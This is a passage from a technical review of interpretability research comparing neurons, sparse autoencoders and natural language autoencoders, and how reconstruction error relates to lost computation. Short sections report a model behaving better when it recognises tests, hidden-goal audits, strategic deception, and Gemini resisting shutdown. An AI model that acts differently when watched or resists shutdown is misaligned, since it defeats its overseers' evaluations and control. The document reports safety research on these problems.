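Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should rate "does" as more likely than "do". They scored each unit by its estimated effect on this gap in likelihood, kept the highest-scoring units, and held all the others at their average activation. A perfect circuit preserves the whole gap when the other units are held at their averages, and removing the circuit eliminates the gap.

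A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to this standard, counting the same neuron on two tokens as two. Circuits of SAE latents had to be about as large, even though the researchers let them include the SAE's error vector as an extra unit.

Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mix the contributions of many neurons, and a less accurate method for estimating each unit's effect. Both choices favoured SAEs. Switching to the activations $h_j$ made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimation method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

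Agreement is a narrow task with template sentences, but Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for the steps of a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The model first has to identify the state. Certain neurons represented this step, and changing their activations changed the answer.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

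### What single neurons do

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had reached this view because they studied small models and old architectures with weak tools. He describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis. It reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

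These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and on steam engines. Some apparent second jobs were errors caused by the tool, which showed only the preceding text and so did not reveal that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

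Cammarata also disputes that networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons. The evidence comes mainly from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception-v1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

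This looks much like feature splitting, except that it happens in the subject model. It suggests a way to decide how finely a dictionary should divide a concept. If a model has one neuron for cars, a dictionary with ten car latents may be drawing distinctions that the model does not use. The test isn't conclusive, because several neurons together could still distinguish cars that no single neuron separates.

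Tigges and colleagues tried to define a neuron's role more precisely. They traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

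- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, where the neuron is strongly active, undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

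The first test is fairly easy to pass, since even a description as vague as "places in the American West" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. Passing the third is more impressive, because a description that fitted the known examples by coincidence would be unlikely to produce stronger ones.

Neurons look more coherent when researchers study their outputs as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking program and to the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

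Shone and Dunlap read neuron outputs with the J-lens, a tool based on a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The technique identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron only ever contributes one concept, since a neuron could contribute different concepts in different passages. The J-lens may also miss contributions that have no obvious name, because it looks for concepts the model can verbalise.

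### What neurons leave unexplained

Using neurons removes the error vector but still leaves an unexplained remainder. In Tigges and colleagues' work, the remainder includes all the weak activations, which have no descriptions and together account for the 2.9% rise in loss. Even in the strong range, simulated activations fail to undo 27% of the reversible damage. The researchers report that the model depends more on stronger activations and that they can describe these more precisely. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the 2–4% that Cammarata does not understand would be some 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

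Neurons also have a counterpart to latent families. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can still read the fact, but they have to combine many neurons to do so.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged the sparsity figures by applying Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed on each token rose in every family of dense models, meaning those without experts:

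| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, which is too many for anyone to read. An SAE typically uses at most one or two hundred latents, though it raises the loss by more. Arora and colleagues' small circuits show that a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons, but someone has to choose the behaviour first.

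The Goodfire figure also leaves out the neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alongside the chosen experts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert intact, so the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in total. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

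The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but argues that the test of a theory is whether it holds in unfamiliar cases, and asks which prompts and documents produced the results. The post suggests trying harder material, including patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The same objection applies to SAEs, as Dorrell's results on French and German text showed. It is serious for anyone who wants to read a model's aims, because dangerous behaviour may appear only in situations that are rare in ordinary text.

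*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But Cammarata blames the architectures of that period for much of the confusion.

Neurons may not be able to replace a dictionary for the residual stream, where researchers train most SAEs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has much more to compress and because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, which a network would probably lack the capacity to correct. If Linsefors is right, neurons would be good units for describing what an MLP computes,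 but the residual stream that they read from would still need untangling.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a short written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the subject model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

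Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better estimates.

This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text that led up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The first stage explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raises this to 60–80% for three Claude models.

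NLAs therefore also leave some variance unexplained. Their FVU of 0.2 to 0.4 is in the same range as the 0.35 or less that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, though the figures are not strictly comparable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1. However, NLAs avoid splitting in its usual form because they have no fixed list of latents, and a description can be as broad or as narrow as English allows.

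The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language might be Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

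The main known fault is confabulation. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually fit the text's theme, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Šekrst and Geld raised a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). Anthropic considers a description good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it, but a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

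Their standard for a real explanation is an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. An NLA description that merely restated the question might still score well, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers and could recompute "Texas" from the question.

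Šekrst and Geld apply the objection to evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. The descriptions would show the same pattern if the activations represented only artificial wording or benchmark formatting, so these results do not establish that the model represents the situation as a test.

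SAE training does not reward good explanations either, but a latent recurs across many texts, so researchers can test its label once and reuse it. An NLA writes a new description each time, so researchers must check each important claim separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. NLAs can evidently help investigators form good hypotheses, although a high reconstruction score does not show that a description is true.

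### Safety work without a complete decomposition

Some researchers have stopped treating complete decomposition as a requirement. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team was disappointed with the field's progress and cited an approximation error in learned dictionaries that "shows no signs of going away". It acknowledged that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, but it could not say how small the error would have to be, or what a given reduction would let anyone do.

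The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. On these tasks, SAEs were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, but classifiers built on them mostly did not generalise better, although the team had predicted they would.

The leading example for this view is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was unusually good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers needed to understand very little of the model's overall computation to do this.

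Google DeepMind's team concludes that "near-complete reverse-engineering is not needed" for making advanced AI go well. It does not want all reverse-engineering work to stop, and concedes that undirected basic science may produce the most important insights. It also warns that proxies can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could pass a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The same concern applies to hidden-goal tests, since a method that finds goals planted by researchers may not find goals that arose on their own.

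Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly focused on a long-term programme to decompose models into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Neurons may have a place in such work, since Shone and Dunlap report in a second post that neurons help auditors find behaviours that training has added to a model.

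Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of unwanted behaviour that need investigation, and a concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. That makes reading a model's written reasoning less useful, though it was one of the simple methods that Google DeepMind's team recommended a year earlier. When the team investigated why Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down, the written reasoning was enough to show that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. If the decisive reasoning isn't written down, investigators have to examine the activations, and whatever their tools leave unexplained matters again.

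## Does reconstruction error measure missing computation?

Researchers usually measure an SAE's reconstruction error by its FVU, the fraction of variance in the activations that the SAE leaves unexplained. But the subject model's later layers do not depend equally on all of that variance, so a small error in a direction they rely on could disrupt the model's computation far more than a large error in a direction they don't use.

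The FVU measures missing computation well in some comparisons. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary's width, the reconstruction error and the increase in the subject model's loss followed a clean power law. Engels and colleagues found that adding parts of the error vector back lowered the loss roughly in proportion to their size. The relationship weakens when other things vary. At the same reconstruction error on GPT-2 Small, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs did, and Gao and colleagues saw the power law break when they changed the number of active latents after training. A lower FVU is therefore good evidence that a wider version of the same SAE is better, but weaker evidence when the designs, layers or subject models differ.

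### Converting a loss increase into training compute

The loss increase measures damage more directly than the FVU, but a given increase is hard to interpret. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because language models learn the easy regularities of text first and need far more compute for each later improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the subject model running on reconstructions.

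The conversion has four steps:

1. Run the subject model on the SAE's reconstructions and record the loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$.
2. Train or find similar models that used different amounts of compute $C$, and fit a curve to their losses. A common choice is $L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower.
3. Find the compute at which the curve equals $L_{\text{SAE}}$.
4. Divide it by the compute that went into the subject model.

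With this curve, the remaining fraction of compute is

$$\frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{C_{\text{intact}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{intact}} - E}{L_{\text{SAE}} - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

In the earlier example, the model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 nats, and the loss recovered is 95%. If $E$ is 1.7 and $b$ is 0.15, the fraction is $(0.3/0.7)^{6.67}$, or about 0.35%. For a weaker model with a loss of 4.0 nats, the fraction would be about 34% after the same increase of 0.4 nats.

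In this example, keeping 10% of the compute would require the loss to rise by no more than 0.12 nats, which means recovering about 98.5% of the loss. The figures Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, 98.2% of the loss and 10% of the compute, are therefore consistent with each other.

Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, objected that this measure takes a lot of work to compute because it requires information about smaller language models as well as the SAE. He also argued that it does not fairly compare SAEs at different places in the network, but largely withdrew that point after Gao replied. The curve also has to be precise, because changing $E$ from 1.7 to 1.6 in the first example would raise the remaining fraction from 0.35% to 1.0%.

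Models with the same average loss can also have different abilities, which makes the result easy to misread. GPT-4 running on reconstructions might still recall facts that a model trained with less compute never learned, but fail at tasks the other model can do. The average depends mostly on common text, so damage to a rarely used ability would hardly change it.

The GPT-4 figure dates from 2024 and comes from one SAE at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used it to show how much reconstructions degrade a model. More recent studies mostly report the loss increase in nats or bits, so it is hard to tell whether newer SAEs do better on the scale used for GPT-4.

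### When one direction holds most of the variance

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values on a few tokens, often the first in a text. These massive activations come from early MLP layers and help create attention sinks, tokens that later attention heads attend to by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers it studied lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

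SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which makes the overall score look good whatever happens elsewhere. If $w$ is the share of the variance along PC1, then

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

When the first term is close to zero, the FVU outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w$ is 0.00112, so a reported FVU of 0.00037 means the SAE left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

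Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents on nine models of up to 9 billion parameters and measured the loss increase for each. Five of them are shown here:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.14 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.26 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 0.115 |
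| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.21 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAE has by far the lowest FVU of the five and the Gemma-2-9B SAE has the highest, yet the Qwen SAE increases the loss more. The FVU outside PC1 fits the loss increases better here, but it is not reliable either. The SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model, had the lowest FVU outside PC1 of all nine (0.11) and still raised the loss by 0.18 nats.

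The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes how, in the middle layers of larger models, changes in the variance of the activations can inflate the share of variance explained, even as reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour less well.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this cut the error outside PC1 by 34% and the loss increase by 44%. The share of variance explained rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, so most of the improvement would not be visible in that score. The gains were much smaller in the other models, where the error outside PC1 fell by 1–5%.

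Leaving PC1 out of the score is not always right, because models use it. Replacing the PC1 component in Llama-3.1-8B with its overall average raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.6 nats. Replacing it with the average for each token position had no measurable effect, so the component is necessary in Llama but seems to contain little information about the text. In Qwen, using the position average still raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.4 nats, so position alone does not explain why the component matters there.

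Massive activations also distort a common way of finding important latents, which is to set each one to zero and see how much the loss rises. TopK SAEs often build PC1 from dozens of latents whose other components cancel out. Zeroing one of them breaks the cancellation and raises the loss a lot, even if the latent corresponds to nothing in the subject model. In GPT-2, only 6% of the 50 most damaging latents had a close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 46% of 50 latents chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in this comparison, 38% of the top 50 had one. After the researchers removed PC1 from the training data, the figure was at least 73% in every affected model. SAEs with an L1 penalty hardly had this problem.

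How much massive activations affect published FVUs depends on how researchers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the FVU outside PC1 is typically only 2–5% higher than the reported FVU, so massive activations do not undermine Engels and colleagues' measurements. For Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times higher on unfiltered text, but removing the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations almost eliminates the difference.

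### Explaining less variance but preserving more behaviour

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, where a higher FVU goes with a better-preserved model. The residual stream carries information forward, so separate SAEs at several layers learn much of the same information. A ReSAE instead uses a linear map with an offset to predict a layer's activation from an earlier layer, and trains the SAE only on what the prediction misses.

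Ordinary SAEs explained 82–90% of the variance at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, and ReSAEs explained 78–86%, depending on the number of active latents. Both had 65,536 latents per layer. But when reconstructions replaced the activations at all four layers, each computed from the original activations, ReSAEs raised the loss less than ordinary SAEs at every level of sparsity. With 320 active latents per layer, ReSAEs gave a loss of 2.40 nats, compared with 2.26 for the intact model.

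In a stricter test, each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered, so errors accumulate. In Pythia, ReSAEs again did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents, but worse with very few. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers raised the loss by 1.6–2.4 nats with ordinary SAEs and by 0.7–1.1 nats with ReSAEs. Both increases far exceed the 0.08 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for a single layer of the same model. Researchers tracing a computation through latents at several layers therefore cannot rely on single-layer scores.

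Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs concentrate on the directions that later computation uses. The comparison is not quite even, because a ReSAE's reconstruction at a later layer also includes the previous layer's reconstruction, passed through the linear map, and so draws on more active latents than an ordinary SAE's. ReSAEs also did worse on a test of removing a misleading association from a classifier without harming the rest of it. Still, the ReSAEs had lower loss despite explaining less variance, so the extra variance that ordinary SAEs captured cannot have mattered much for prediction.

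### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In GPT-2 Small, an SAE error's effect on the model's predictions depends on more than the error's size. In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced the model's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. SAEs tend to make latents too weak, but this did not explain the result.

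The finding is weaker evidence than it seemed that SAEs lose something especially important, because it compares SAE error with error in a random direction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random error falls mostly where they vary little. In Delisle and Tan's results for GPT-2, replacing the activation's component along a random direction with its average raised the loss by 0.01 nats, while doing the same to the second principal component raised it by 0.29.

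Later in 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison using random directions that matched the statistics of real activations. Against this baseline, the SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful. The simplest explanation is that SAE errors lie in the directions where real activations vary, where any error does more damage. Gurnee's measurements still show that the length of an error predicts its effect poorly, but they are not good evidence that SAEs systematically miss the most important features.

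### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

A low FVU might also be misleading because the SAE reconstructs activations accurately but combines the wrong directions to do so. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* using artificial activations. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 features present on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, exactly matching the data.

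When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the features, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation left less room for alternative solutions.

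A rough calculation shows why so many alternatives exist. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones missed, would leave about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, of the squared length unexplained. With a good enough way of choosing latents, a dictionary unrelated to the true features could therefore reconstruct these activations better than the trained BatchTopK SAE did.

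The researchers also tested a more realistic case in which some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. The missing features were mostly rare, as defenders of larger dictionaries would expect, but these SAEs already had as many latents as there were features, so a lack of width was not the cause.

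Because the true features in real activations are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they had restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed. A third could adjust each decoder direction, as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, this third version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. It also came close to ordinary SAEs on tests of interpretability, text classification with single latents, and fact editing.

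The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to whatever perpendicular direction training favours. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with fully fixed decoder directions is a better test. It explained 58% of the variance, which is an FVU of 0.42, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary SAE. It was also clearly worse than the ordinary SAE at editing facts, but about as good at classifying text. Reconstruction error therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones on a real model, and does so better than some tests that researchers introduced to improve on it.

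In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on normal Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies that had random weights. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many cases, the two sets of SAEs had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores, although the random copies had learned nothing about language.

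The likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any particular word is rare, and a random network gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, reconstruction was often much worse and interpretability scores fell to about chance. Part of an SAE's score on a trained model may likewise come from identifying which words are in the text, without capturing what the model has learned to do with them.

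Other measures did distinguish the trained models from the random copies. Latents in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features. Loss recovered cannot be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

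### Testing effects on behaviour directly

Even an SAE that preserves the subject model's predictions might give a misleading account of how the model produces them. Explanations built from latents often assume that their effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, test this assumption. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents, remove different subsets of them from the activation, and measure a behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are". They then fit a model that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds these effects up. The additivity residual is the fraction of the variance in behaviour that the best such model misses:

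$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\,(g(S) - a(S))^2}{\operatorname{Var}\, g(S)}$$

Here $g(S)$ is the behaviour when the latents in $S$ remain, and $a$ ranges over additive models. Suppose one latent alone changes the behaviour by 1, another alone by 2, and both together by 5. The values for the four subsets are then 0, 1, 2 and 5, and their variance is 3.5. The best additive model has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the residual is about 7% of the variance.

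Ma and colleagues measured six behaviours in three models. In most cases the additive model worked well. The correlation between its ranking of latent combinations and the true ranking averaged 0.978, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.996. The effects of steering a model by adding latents' directions to an activation were harder to predict. For 16 latents meant to improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers to exam questions, the additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%.

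The researchers also rotated the 16 latents' contributions into other directions in the same subspace, keeping their sum the same. The original latents had a smaller residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the median residual was 2%, compared with 12% after rotation. This is better evidence than a low FVU that SAE latents correspond to something the model uses, because SAE training does not reward additive effects on behaviour.

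Across six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, the FVU barely predicted when the additive model would be wrong about whether removing latents strengthened or weakened a behaviour. Its correlation with these mistakes was between −0.11 and −0.01, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for the additivity residual. But Ma and colleagues left the error vector in place throughout, so their experiment tests how the latents combine, not what the SAE leaves out. The additivity residual also has an advantage because it comes from the same interventions as the mistakes it predicts.

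Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, do replace the whole activation, and try to certify that the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive ability. Apart from allowances for limited data, their certificate is an upper bound on the original model's loss:

$$R(M) \leq R(\text{SAE}) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(\text{SAE})$ is the loss with reconstructions that use only latents seen in a separate sample of text. The second term, $\epsilon$, is the average absolute change in loss caused by the SAE. $\eta$ is the share of new inputs that need a latent that doesn't appear in that sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that the researchers' measure allows, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. An SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

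This is a weak requirement, but the SAEs for layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama 3 8B could not meet it with any amount of data. Layer 16 narrowly fails even though the model's loss with reconstructions was 10.7 bits, well below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing. Adding 5.4 bits for the change in loss and 0.9 for missing latents brings the total to 17.05. The certificate counts the SAE's damage twice, first in the loss with reconstructions and again in $\epsilon$.

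The failures may also be due more to the evaluation than to the SAEs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest latents for every SAE, whether or not it was trained with that rule. At layer 16, the loss rose by 5.4 bits, or 3.8 nats. Delisle and Tan's SAE for layer 16 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B raised it by only 0.09 nats. The two evaluations used different text and calculated the loss differently, but such a large gap suggests that the imposed rule, or some other mismatch, caused much of the 3.8-nat increase.

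Their more useful result is that, in Llama 3 8B, how much an SAE's error grows depends on the layer where it is introduced. They inserted reconstructions at different layers and tracked how far the altered computation departed from the original. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while errors from layers 24 to 30 grew little or not at all. Reconstructions in the later layers were also more accurate initially. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers. Where the pattern holds, the same FVU could mean serious damage in an early layer and very little in a late one. Even at layer 30 of 32, where the SAE passed comfortably, the model's most likely next token changed about a third of the time.

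## Do larger models leave more unexplained?

Most measurements so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the models people most want to inspect are far larger. There are two reasons to expect the unexplained share to grow with the size of the subject model. A larger model stores more rare facts, so it probably has more features that lack a latent. Its activations also have more dimensions, so a fixed number of active latents must account for more.

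In most public comparisons, larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct with the same number of active latents. But some model families show no such effect, and where it does appear, the way researchers set up the comparison may explain much of it.

### Language models with a fixed number of active latents

In the earliest comparison, from 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error also fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. For example, if the error fell as $n^{-0.20}$ for a small model and $n^{-0.15}$ for a large one, where $n$ is the number of latents, halving it would take 32 times as many latents for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one. The researchers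 scaled every activation to length 1 before training, so longer activations in the larger models cannot explain the result.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layer of each public model they tested, making every dictionary four times as wide as the activations. The table gives the SAEs' error outside PC1, the direction that massive activations dominate, and the error left by a much simpler method, which describes every activation using the next 64 principal components.

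| Model | Latents | SAE error outside PC1 | Principal-component error outside PC1 | Loss increase with SAE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.080 |

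In the Pythia family, the SAE error rises steadily with model size even though the dictionaries get wider. The ordinary FVU shows no such trend. It is 0.020 for the smallest model and 0.013 for the largest, with lower values in between.

Comparison with principal components suggests that the error rises because larger Pythia models spread their variance over more directions, so any description that uses 64 numbers captures less of it. The SAE's error is about 35% of the principal components' error in the three smaller Pythia models and 38% in the largest, so the SAE's advantage over the simpler method hardly changes. In Gemma 2, the principal components do equally well at both sizes, and the SAE error barely changes. The Pythia trend also fits inneratom-ai's finding that larger dense models need more neurons on each token.

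Much of the Pythia trend may therefore come from keeping the number of active latents at 64. That is an eighth of the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M but only one sixty-fourth in Pythia-6.9B, which would need 512 active latents to match the smaller model's proportion. On GPT-2 Small, doubling the active latents from 64 to 128 cut the error outside PC1 by 24%. If three doublings each did the same for Pythia-6.9B, its error would fall from 0.28 to about 0.13, close to that of Pythia-70M. This is a rough extrapolation from a different model, but it shows that the answer could depend on what researchers hold fixed. Even if it is right, the larger model is still harder to interpret, because someone would have to read 512 latents for every token.

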